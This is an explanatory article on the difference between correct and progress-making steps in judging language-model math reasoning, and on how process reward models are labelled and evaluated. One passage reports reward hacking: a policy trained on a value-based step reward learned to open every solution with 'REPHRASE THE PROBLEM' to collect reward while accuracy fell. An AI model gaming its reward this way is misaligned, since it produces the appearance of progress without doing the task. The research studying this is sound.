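# Step correctness and step progress in judging partial reasoning on unsolved problems

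## What is the difference between a correct step and a step that makes progress?

A large language model, a program trained to continue text, usually attacks a mathematical problem by writing out its reasoning step by step before giving an answer. Someone reading a partial attempt can judge whether the latest step is correct and whether it brings a solution any closer. These two judgements mostly agree on school exercises but often differ on harder problems, and language models now work on very hard ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several recent cases, including OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous question of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The paper's benchmark gives an AI up to 72 hours on each problem, and anyone supervising an attempt that long would like to know well before the end whether it is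 making progress.

### Terms

A step is one unit of a written attempt, such as a claim, a calculation or a choice of method. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe rules as simple as splitting the text at every sentence or blank line, and warn that the resulting steps can vary a lot in size. The prefix is the problem together with all the steps so far. A policy is a model treated as a rule for choosing the next step, and a rollout is one continuation that the policy samples from a prefix through to a final answer. Sampling is random, so rollouts from the same prefix can end differently. The share that end correctly estimates the policy's chance of success from that prefix.

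A verifier is anything that checks all or part of an attempt, such as a script that compares final answers, a proof checker or a second language model. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples attempts, gives each a score (the reward), and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats reinforcement learning as a framework for making sequential decisions whose consequences arrive late. This fits a long proof, which may be judged only once it is complete. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or the complete solution. A process reward scores individual steps, and a process reward model is trained to produce these scores. The meaning of the score varies, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions correctness, plausibility and progress.

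### Validity and progress

A step is valid if its conclusion is true and follows from what precedes it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls a step erroneous if it fails either condition. Validity can be defined exactly for problems that fit into formal logic. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step in a logic puzzle as valid if the step is consistent with the puzzle's clues and rules and its denial is inconsistent with them. An SMT solver, software that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, tests both conditions. The test does not depend on who will write the next step, so two judges with the same premises who make no mistakes must reach the same verdict.

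Papers differ on how to judge the steps that follow a mistake. Jia and colleagues hold that later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined. They therefore label whole prefixes, and once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it counts as wrong. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead uses a grading prompt that credits a substep with sound internal logic even if an earlier one was wrong. Both conventions are workable, but the same attempt can look mostly right under one and mostly wrong under the other.

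*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines a step's progress as the change it makes in the likelihood of reaching a correct final answer, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. That likelihood depends on the policy, or solver, that continues the work. Suppose a student has a 30 percent chance of finishing a proof, reads one more line, and now has a 60 percent chance. The line made a good deal of progress for that student, but none for a professor who would have finished anyway. A claim that a step makes progress therefore has to specify the solver and, strictly, how long the solver gets.

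Lee and Hockenmaier record another reading, in which a step makes progress if it belongs to a known correct solution. In the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers, 5 + 7 = 12 is a good first step because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 complete the solution. This reading requires a known solution but no solver, and it penalizes good steps that belong to other solutions. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, make the same objection to scoring by similarity to a reference solution, because several paths lead to the same answer and no single one is a reliable standard.

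Neither validity nor progress implies the other. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which human annotators marked the errors. Among the solutions to olympiad-level problems that reached the right answer, 51.8 percent contained an invalid step. Those invalid steps may not have helped, since a model can guess the answer and write bad reasoning around it. It is easier to see how an invalid step can help by looking closely at one proof.

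### Four steps toward one theorem

The theorem is that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first few are 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23. The prefix consists of the theorem and one supposition, aimed at a contradiction, that p₁, p₂, …, pₙ is a complete list of such primes. Their product is P.

The step "Let N = 4P − 1. No prime on the list divides N" is both correct and useful. It is correct because every listed prime divides 4P, so one that also divided N would have to divide their difference, which is 1. It is useful because only a few lines of the proof remain. N is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. If they all left remainder 1, their product N would too, but N leaves remainder 3. So at least one prime factor of N leaves remainder 3, and it is missing from the list. *Primes of the Form ax+b*, a page from William Stein's number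 theory textbook, applies the construction to actual numbers. The list 3, 7 gives N = 83, a new prime that leaves remainder 3. Adding 83 to the list gives 6971, which is also prime. Adding 6971 gives 48,601,811, which is 61 × 796,751, so N need not be prime. Here 61 leaves remainder 1, and 796,751 is the new prime that leaves remainder 3.

Another writer might continue from the same prefix with "P is odd". This is also correct, since every listed prime is odd, but it doesn't advance the proof. The proof needs N to be odd, and 4P − 1 is odd whatever P is. Ali and colleagues point out that a model can restate facts it already has, or derive trivial variants of them, and every line will be valid. They propose rewarding only novel deductions, roughly those that follow from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, and that don't merely repeat a clue. In the primes proof, this rule would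 still credit the first statement that P is odd and deny credit only to repetitions of it. New information is a fair stand-in for progress in a logic puzzle, where each new fact rules out some arrangements, but in number theory one can deduce new facts about P forever without getting closer to a proof.

The step "Let N = 4P + 3. No prime on the list divides N" is flawed, because 3 is on the list and divides both 4P and 3, so it divides N. With the list 3, 7, the construction gives 87 = 3 × 29, and 29 leaves remainder 1, so there is no new prime with remainder 3. Coombes starts with this attempt in *Are There Infinitely Many 4k + 3 Primes?* and examines where it fails. A listed prime that divides N must also divide 3, so 3 is the only listed prime that can divide N. If 3 is left out of the product, the claim holds. The list 3, 7 then gives 4 × 7 + 3 = 31, a new prime with remainder 3, and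 the rest of the proof works as before.

Whether the flawed step made progress depends on which solver continues from it. A solver that tests its claims on small cases will soon reach 87 and find the repair. It is probably better off than it was with the prefix alone, because it already has nearly the right N. A solver that builds on its earlier lines without checking them will finish with a wrong proof, so the step set it back. Setlur and colleagues allow for the first case when they argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to discovering an answer.

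Label schemes tend to grade correct steps by their usefulness but group all incorrect steps together. Xia and colleagues sort steps into positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct, no progress) and negative (incorrect). *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has separate labels for useful, mechanical and redundant steps and for needless backtracking, but a single label for errors, which carries the heaviest penalty.

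That heap would contain both the 4P + 3 attempt and the claim "Every number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 is prime." The claim would finish the theorem at once if it were true, but 15, 27, 35 and 39 all leave remainder 3 and none of them is prime. Weakening "every number" to "infinitely many numbers" puts the solver back at the start, because the result is the theorem itself, still unproved. The mistake in the 4P + 3 attempt can be repaired by removing one factor from a product, which leaves the solver with a working construction.

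### Steps with no truth value

"Try induction" is neither true nor false. Neither is "look for a number that no listed prime divides", which is the plan behind N and arguably the most valuable line anyone could write at that point. Logicians have no agreed account of what validity would mean for commands, and a checker that must mark every line right or wrong has no basis for judging them. It could check a related claim, such as "induction proves this theorem", but the writer never made that claim. A guess such as "perhaps N should leave remainder 3" is a mixed case, because its content may be true or false but the writer only proposes it as something to try.

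Such steps can still be judged by whether a solver does better with them than without them. Under the grading prompt in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, for example, a grader keeps a step as useful if it sets a relevant subgoal, defines a variable or breaks the problem down, even when the result isn't correct yet.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also measured how much such steps affect a model's final answer. They used one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten competition-style mathematics problems, which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They sorted the sentences in these attempts by function. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that restarted just before it, excluded restarts whose replacement sentence meant much the same thing, and compared the final answers.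 Sentences that stated a plan, or that expressed doubt and turned back, shifted the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated.

When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect on its answer. The two results are compatible because a calculation changes the answer the model would give at that point, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation nearly inevitable.

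Twenty attempts is a small sample. The measure also shows only how much the answers shift, not whether they improve, so a plan that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as high as one that leads it to the right one. Measuring progress requires comparing how many rollouts were correct with and without the plan.

### Three senses of "unsolved"

Counting right answers works only if some rollouts succeed and someone can recognise which ones did. On an unsolved problem, one or both of these conditions may not hold, depending on what "unsolved" means.

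"Unsolved" may mean that no rollout of the model succeeds. The judge may still have a complete solution and can use it to check validity as easily as ever, but rollouts no longer give a useful measure of progress. As Setlur and colleagues point out, a weak policy has almost no chance of success from most prefixes, so a step changes that chance by almost nothing, and good steps look the same as bad ones. Whether a problem is unsolved in this sense depends on how many rollouts were run. A policy with a 1 percent chance of success will produce no successes in 100 independent rollouts about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power 100).

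Or it may mean that the judge has no reference solution, though one may exist somewhere. Xia and colleagues note that for mathematical problems the final answer is usually available, while reference steps often are not. A judge with only the answer can still estimate progress by scoring rollouts, but has to assess the validity of each step on its merits. A proof typically has no separate answer to match, so the judge has to assess the whole argument. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a model to find the first wrong step without human labels or known answers, using only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the marks "correct" and "incorrect".

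A solution can also exist but be unavailable to nearly everyone. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project whose contributors set problems from their own research that they had already solved but never published. Outsiders had no proof to compare an attempt with, but the contributors knew that every problem was solvable and roughly how hard each one was.

A problem is unsolved in the strongest sense when nobody knows a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and an AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and the other four AI systems scored zero. Lean can still check whether a proof of an open problem is valid, because it doesn't need a reference solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert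 Review* (2026) also reports that a checker passed proofs of three previously open statements, and that human experts then confirmed those proofs.

Progress is harder to judge than correctness, because the problem may have no solution. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which asks for concrete objects such as a graph or a polynomial. Its makers estimate that 10 to 40 percent of its problems are unsolvable. On those problems, no step raises a solver's chances, however promising it looks. When a solution does exist, Lean can score rollouts, but the first one to pass also solves the problem. Until then, every prefix has zero successes, so the scores can't show which prefixes are closer to a solution.

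## Do existing step verifiers measure correctness, progress or a mixture?

Existing step verifiers mostly measure correctness, but many also mix in an estimate of the solver's chances of success. A process reward model learns to predict the labels in its training data, so the meaning of its score depends on who or what labelled the steps and with what instructions. Researchers have used human annotators, rollouts and other language models as labellers, and the same step can get a different label from each.

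### Human labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake". They defined this as a step where "the information expressed is incorrect", or one after which the correct solution is out of reach "without undoing that step". Every step before the major mistake got the label "correct", and that step and all later ones got "incorrect". After cleaning, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

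The "or" in that definition joins two different tests. The first is whether the step is valid. The second is whether the argument can still succeed without undoing the step, which resembles a test of progress but rules out very little. In the primes proof, "P is odd" passes both tests, because it's true and the writer can ignore it. A true deduction never has to be undone, since adding it to an argument doesn't reduce what one can prove. The steps that fail only the second test are commitments, such as "now add the number of boxes to the number of pens in each box". That instruction is neither true nor false, but the writer has to withdraw it to get the right total. These labels therefore combine validity with a check for dead ends, and they cannot mark a step as helpful.

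Uesato and colleagues also trained a verifier on outcomes alone, labelling every step of a sampled solution "correct" if the final answer was right. Such a verifier estimates the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, which reinforcement learning researchers call the value of the prefix. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with outcome-based labels only 77 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that a model learns to recognise a bad step more easily than it learns to work out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where they expected bad steps to rarely lead to right answers. That expectation seems less likely to hold for olympiad problems, given how many of the solutions with right answers in ProcessBench contain an invalid step.

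The verifier trained on human labels wasn't a pure measure of validity either, because its training started from the weights of the outcome-trained verifier. The researchers did this because the human dataset was small. The two verifiers performed about equally well. Among selected solutions with right answers, 11.4 percent contained a wrong step when majority voting selected them, compared with 4.4 percent for the outcome-trained verifier and 3.5 percent for the one trained on human labels. The annotators disagreed too often for the difference between the two verifiers to mean much.

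About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced a separate label for steps that make progress. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 wrote to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any step that fits neither description is negative. Labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route.

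The classes are less distinct than this description suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues say the neutral label is for ambiguity, when a step is subtly misleading or is a technically valid but poor suggestion. A correct step can also be negative if the labeller finds it unreasonable. Labellers judged progress by eye, and nobody checked whether a solver did better with a positive step than without it.

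In an early phase of the project, labellers rated several candidate next steps, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. Many attempts got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress. The researchers then switched to labelling whole solutions up to the first negative step, and this method produced about 95 percent of the dataset.

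"Let's Verify Step by Step" scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct, counting neutral steps as correct. Using this score to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. Counting neutral steps as negative solved 77.4 percent, a difference of four problems. When the score was the lowest step probability instead of the product, counting neutral as correct solved 77.6 percent and counting it as negative solved 77.8 percent. The test could hardly have shown a benefit from detecting progress, because steps that add nothing to a finished solution don't change its answer.

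### Rollout labels

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Starting from the end of each step, a 7-billion-parameter model finishes the solution N times, and a script compares each final answer with the known one. If k of the N answers are right, the step gets one of two labels:

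- soft label = k / N
- hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0

The soft label estimates the value of the prefix that ends with the step. Setlur and colleagues define progress as the change in value, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. Their process advantage verifiers learn to predict that difference. If reading one more line raises a student's chance of finishing a proof from 30 to 60 percent, that line gets a soft label of about 0.6. If the next line merely repeats it, the repetition also gets about 0.6, although the first line made progress of 0.3 and the second made none.

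Hard labels lose even more information. Wang and colleagues used N = 8, and a solver with success probability q succeeds at least once in eight independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. This is 94 percent for q = 30 percent and 99.9 percent for q = 60 percent, so the line that doubled the student's chances makes almost no difference to the hard label. For q = 1 percent it is only 8 percent, so a correct opening step on a hard problem will usually get a 0. If every rollout fails, all the steps get the same label.

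The hard label can also be too generous. The "Let N = 4P + 3" attempt would get a 1 if the solver found the counterexample and repaired the construction in just one of eight rollouts. When the solver is competent and the problem is easy, a hard label roughly tests whether the solution is beyond repair. The harder the problem, the more the label depends on whether the solver can solve it at all.

A verifier trained on human labels doesn't have this weakness. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, GPT-4 solved a trigonometry problem only about once in a thousand tries, but their verifier still picked out a correct solution. If the labels had come from the attempts of a solver with that success rate, the opening step would have received a hard label of 0 more than 99 percent of the time.

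Wang and colleagues trained their verifier on the hard labels, mainly because a language model can easily learn to output one of two marks. When the verifier chose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter model to each of 500 MATH problems, 47.0 percent of its choices had the right answer, compared with 45.3 percent for an outcome-trained verifier and 45.4 percent for majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. This is evidence that the scores help to find right answers, but an estimate of value could do that without being much good at locating mistakes.

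### Two scores from three classes

PRM800K's neutral class makes it possible to separate validity from usefulness again. Xia and colleagues did this with ReasonEval, a family of verifiers that they trained on the dataset. For each step, ReasonEval outputs the probabilities of the three human labels, and Xia and colleagues combine them as follows:

- validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)
- redundancy = p(neutral)

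A low redundancy score doesn't mean that a step is useful. Suppose one step has probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for positive, neutral and negative, and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both have a redundancy score of 0.1, but their validity scores are 0.9 and 0.2. The nearest thing to a progress score is p(positive), which equals validity minus redundancy. When the researchers used p(positive) to measure validity, it detected errors less well than the sum of p(positive) and p(neutral), as one would expect if the labellers' idea of "positive" included something besides correctness.

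The test of the validity score used 159 solutions with right answers, 83 of which contained an invalid step. The redundancy test used 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of them with a redundant step. Both tests measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a verifier ranks a randomly chosen faulty step as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50 percent. At the level of single steps, the best version of ReasonEval scored 92.8 percent on invalid steps, but no version scored above 72.2 percent on redundant ones. The Math-Shepherd verifier scored 77.2 percent on invalid steps and 53.0 percent on redundant ones, barely better than guessing. Its training labels had only two classes, and repeating a true line has little effect on whether some rollout succeeds.

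Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to the ambiguity of redundancy. They also found that base models with higher MATH scores made better detectors of invalid steps but not of redundant ones. More mathematical skill may not help much in detecting redundancy if the labellers were unsure what counted as progress.

### The Qwen comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the kinds of label more directly. The team trained one verifier on PRM800K, one on Math-Shepherd's data, and two on a new set of 860,000 solutions. One of these two used labels from rollouts, and the other used labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that read each solution and judged its steps.

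ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. Its four parts range from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The F1 score for each part is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a verifier can't score well by flagging everything or nothing. In the best-of-8 test, a model writes eight solutions to each problem, the verifier picks one, and a script checks its final answer.

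| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench, average F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part | Best-of-8, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 64.3 |
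| Majority voting, no verifier | – | – | – | – | 66.2 |

On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels scored highest, with the least training data. But the human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, also contains different solutions, many of which OpenAI had picked for their convincing mistakes, so the labels may not explain all of its lead. The judge and Qwen's rollouts labelled the same solutions, so the gap between their scores (46.5 for the judge, 40.1 for rollouts) is cleaner evidence that rollout labels are worse for training a verifier to find errors.

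Verifiers trained on rollout labels did best on grade-school problems and much worse on olympiad ones. The verifier trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted 91.2 percent of the error-free solutions on the GSM8K part, but only 54.4 percent on Omni-MATH. This is consistent with how hard labels work, since they mark correct steps as 0 when the solver is too weak for the problem. But the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem, accepting 95.0 percent of the error-free solutions and finding only 4.0 percent of the errors, so weak solvers can't be the only cause.

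Zhang and colleagues argue that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and that rollout labels instead train a value model, which predicts future success. Their other experiments support this. When they required more than one of eight rollouts to succeed before labelling a step correct, results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. They also kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed about the location of the error. About 40 percent remained, and a verifier trained on those alone found errors about as well as one trained on all 860,000 of the judge's labels. Some of the disagreement must be noise from using only eight rollouts, but losing 60 percent of the data suggests that the two methods also measure different things.

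In a larger run, hard and soft labels performed about equally without this filter, but hard labels were clearly better with it. Soft labels carry more information about a solver's chances, but that information seems to interfere with finding errors. The released 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8, finally beating majority voting.

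### Why the order reversed

In best-of-8, verifiers trained on rollout labels outperformed those trained on human labels, but both did worse than majority voting without a verifier. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking of the two label types to best-of-8 checking only the final answer.

An example from Uesato and colleagues shows how scoring a verifier by the final answer of the solution it picks can penalise a good judge of validity. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that there are 2 days in a day, multiplies by 2 and answers 12, which is right. A verifier that measures validity should reject this solution. If it then picks one with cleaner reasoning but a subtle late mistake that makes the answer wrong, it loses a point, whereas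 a verifier that judges only whether a solution reaches 12 does not.

The Qwen team checked a sample of right-answer solutions by hand and found flawed steps in a substantial share, which grew with the difficulty of the problems. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with right answers but flawed steps, and most verifiers miss most of the errors in them. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, the verifier trained on human labels located 38.2 percent of the errors, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 3.8 percent. Even the Qwen team's own released verifiers located only 53.9 and 58.1 percent. The GSM8K part contributes just seven cases to these averages, but the gap between human labels and Math-Shepherd's data is also large on Omni-MATH's 259 cases, where the two verifiers located 28.2 and 1.2 percent of the errors.

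This explains how a poor detector of errors can do well in best-of-8, but it only partly explains the reversal in the table. The verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted nearly every flawed solution with a right answer, yet it scored slightly below the one trained on human labels, 64.3 against 64.9. Accepting such solutions helps only if the verifier can also distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The reversal is also small. Training on rollout labels gave an average score one point higher than training on human labels across seven problem sets, and about two thirds of that lead came from Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9 and 37.1. On OlympiadBench, training on human labels gave a slightly higher score.

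How one combines the step scores matters too. The table's best-of-8 figures come from multiplying them together, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct. It makes little sense for values. A solution whose value climbs from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 is nearly finished, yet the product is 0.16. The last value already takes account of everything before it, and Zhang and colleagues found that using it alone worked better for their rollout-trained verifiers and worse for those with human or judge labels. (It made no real difference for the original Math-Shepherd verifier, which scored 64.1 with the last value and 64.2 with the product.)

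Some verifiers may hardly be judging steps. Four publicly available verifiers, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, so these verifiers were often choosing between solutions by how plausible the answer looked. That can work well on problems with short numerical answers, but it doesn't help with checking a partial proof.

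### Correct but useless steps

ProcessBench counts a solution full of padding as error-free, so it can't show whether a verifier detects a lack of progress. Two other benchmarks contain useless steps that were inserted deliberately.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, used GPT-4o to introduce flaws into correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Two of its nine categories, redundancy and circularity, concern steps that don't harm the answer. A redundant step can be deleted without breaking the solution, and a circular one returns to an earlier step. The scores below combine performance on good and flawed steps, and random guessing gets 50. The last column averages four categories of outright error, such as contradictions and false statements.

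| Judge | Redundant steps | Circular steps | Outright errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| o1-mini (394 cases only) | 65.6 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.4 | 70.9 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 50.1 | 63.9 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 54.8 | 48.1 | 63.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 56.4 | 62.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 55.1 | 71.0 |
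| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 58.8 | 73.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | 44.0 | 50.3 | 45.7 |

The larger Qwen verifier detected outright errors better than any of the general-purpose models, but did no better than chance on redundant steps. The second result is a failure only if the verifier is supposed to measure progress, because its training labels were meant to record only validity, and a redundant step is valid. ReasonEval-7B, trained on labels that distinguished neutral steps, had the best redundancy score of the specialised verifiers. The best of the general-purpose models, which were 2024 language models simply told what to look for, scored higher still on redundancy, but far below people.

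Song and colleagues also ran a best-of-8 test on seven verifiers and found almost no correlation between the results and the verifiers' benchmark scores (−0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). The sample was small, though, and the results barely differed, ranging from 72.7 to 75.1 percent. A verifier's best-of-8 score is evidently weak evidence of what it measures at each step.

The most detailed test of useless steps is RIV-GSM8K, which Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, built from 7,473 GSM8K solutions and 20,181 added steps. If a solution contains the line "Adults = 10 × 8 = 80", the benchmark might repeat the line word for word, paraphrase it, or break it into several tiny steps. It might also add a circular check that divides 80 by 10 and multiplies the result by 10 again, or an irrelevant remark about families who go to ball games. GPT-4o wrote all the added steps except the exact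 duplicates. Lee and Yu checked 30 examples of each type GPT-4o wrote and found that nearly all the circular and irrelevant ones were as intended, but four of the broken-up ones were not.

The table gives the percentage of added steps that each verifier kept, so lower is better if the aim is to catch useless steps. The last column gives the percentage of original steps kept, as a range over the five types. ThinkPRM is another family of step verifiers, and CAID is Lee and Yu's own measure.

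| Verifier | Duplicate | Paraphrase | Broken up | Circular | Irrelevant | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval 7B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 15.1 | 96–99 |
| ReasonEval 34B | 77.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 37.6 | 3.3 | 91–96 |
| ThinkPRM 1.5B | 62.6 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 73–78 |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 68.5 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 80–89 |
| ThinkPRM 14B | 85.8 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 91.2 | 84.7 | 87–93 |
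| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.8 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 97.5 | 94–96 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 83.7 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 95–96 |
| CAID | 0.0 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 1.9 | 16.0 | 48–58 |

The smaller Qwen verifier kept 96.8 percent of the duplicates and 96.1 percent of the original steps around them, so it did not distinguish between the two. The smallest ThinkPRM rejected more duplicates, but it also rejected about a quarter of the original steps. Only ReasonEval kept a high proportion of the original steps and also successfully rejected some useless ones. It was very good at rejecting irrelevant remarks and mediocre at rejecting circular checks, and it kept most duplicates.

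The "broken up" column is harder to interpret than the others because its tiny steps replace the original line, whereas the other types leave that line in place. One of the tiny steps does the multiplication that the solution needs, so a verifier that rejected them all would reject a necessary step.

CAID catches far more of the added steps, but it doesn't evaluate the mathematics. It uses small language models to measure how similar a step is to the previous one, how similar it is to the question, how much information it carries for its length, and how much it changes the meaning of the text so far. Identical lines are perfectly similar, so CAID was guaranteed to catch every duplicate. However, it left only about half the original steps alone, although it nearly always proposed merging the rest with their neighbours rather than deleting them. Its test of relevance would also be risky in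 research mathematics, where a crucial lemma may share few words with the theorem.

A follow-up experiment suggests that some repetitive steps do help a solver. Lee and Yu had an 8-billion-parameter model answer GSM8K questions from shortened versions of its own solutions. Deleting the steps that CAID found repetitive, irrelevant or wordy raised accuracy from 82.0 to 84.5 percent. When they also deleted the steps that barely changed the meaning of the text so far, accuracy fell to 76.7 percent. This left little more than a quarter of the steps, so it may have removed some important ones by accident. Lee and Yu think that steps with little new content can still connect the others. If so, these steps raised that solver's chances and so made progress by Setlur and colleagues' definition.

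All these tests use problems with known answers, and GSM8K's are grade-school arithmetic. Each added step was known to be useless because an existing solution worked without it. This limited the tests to a few obvious kinds of useless step, such as repetition and digression. On an unsolved problem, a useless step is more likely to be a new lemma that is true and looks relevant but doesn't help solve the problem. Neither benchmark contains steps like that, and an annotator would need to know a good deal about how the problem can be solved to label one reliably.

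## How can progress be turned into a reward, and why use a separate prover?

Rewarding correct steps also rewards a solver for writing true but useless lemmas. Setlur and colleagues propose rewarding progress instead, measured by how much each step changes a model's chance of reaching the right answer. They recommend measuring this with a separate model, the prover policy (μ), rather than the model in training, the base policy (π), because rewards based on π's own chances add nothing to ordinary training on final answers.

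### Value and advantage

Let s be the prefix and a the next step.

- Q^π(s, a) is the chance that π reaches the right answer if the next step is a and π writes the rest.
- V^π(s) is the chance before π has chosen a step. It is the average of Q^π over the steps π might write, weighted by how likely π is to write each one.
- A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the advantage, or progress.

Writing a step only adds text to the prefix, so the value before a step equals the value after the previous step. At any prefix, π's advantages average to zero because V^π is the average of Q^π. Replacing π with μ in these definitions gives Q^μ, V^μ and A^μ.

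### Why not reward the value itself?

Beam search builds several solutions in parallel. It samples a few next steps from each prefix in the beam, scores the results, and keeps a fixed number of the best. The conference version of the paper by Setlur and colleagues gives an example with two prefixes, three candidate steps from each, and a beam that holds two. The last column below is the value plus half the advantage.

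| Prefix | V before | Q after | Advantage | Q + 0.5 × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.750 |
| First | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.450 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.600 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.225 |

A search that ranks by Q keeps the steps at 0.70 and 0.55. The 0.55 step lowered the chance of success, yet it displaces a step that raised the chance from 0.30 to 0.50, so the search drops the second prefix. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to Q mixing the merit of a step with the promise of the prefix it started from. When half the advantage is added to Q, the search keeps one step from each prefix.

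If π finished one solution from each of the two prefixes kept, and the two attempts were independent, ranking by Q would do slightly better. At least one attempt would succeed 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent when the advantage is added to the ranking. The case for adding the advantage is that the search will go on choosing among new steps, and that two prefixes that share most of their text may fail for the same reason. Setlur and colleagues accept that ranking by Q does no harm on some problems, and that the difficulty goes away if the beam is large enough.

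Rewarding value causes a more obvious problem in training. When Setlur and colleagues used Q^μ as the step reward, the base policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating the problem doesn't change a strong prover's chance of solving it, so the restatement earns a large reward under Q^μ and none under A^μ. Three of the paper's four sample solutions end in a wrong answer. One gives the number of four-person committees from a club of 25 as 104,005, when it is 12,650. Using the original base policy's values as step rewards also failed, with test accuracy falling while the training reward kept rising.

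### Why π's own advantages add nothing

Setlur and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward into what they call the effective reward:

effective reward = Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

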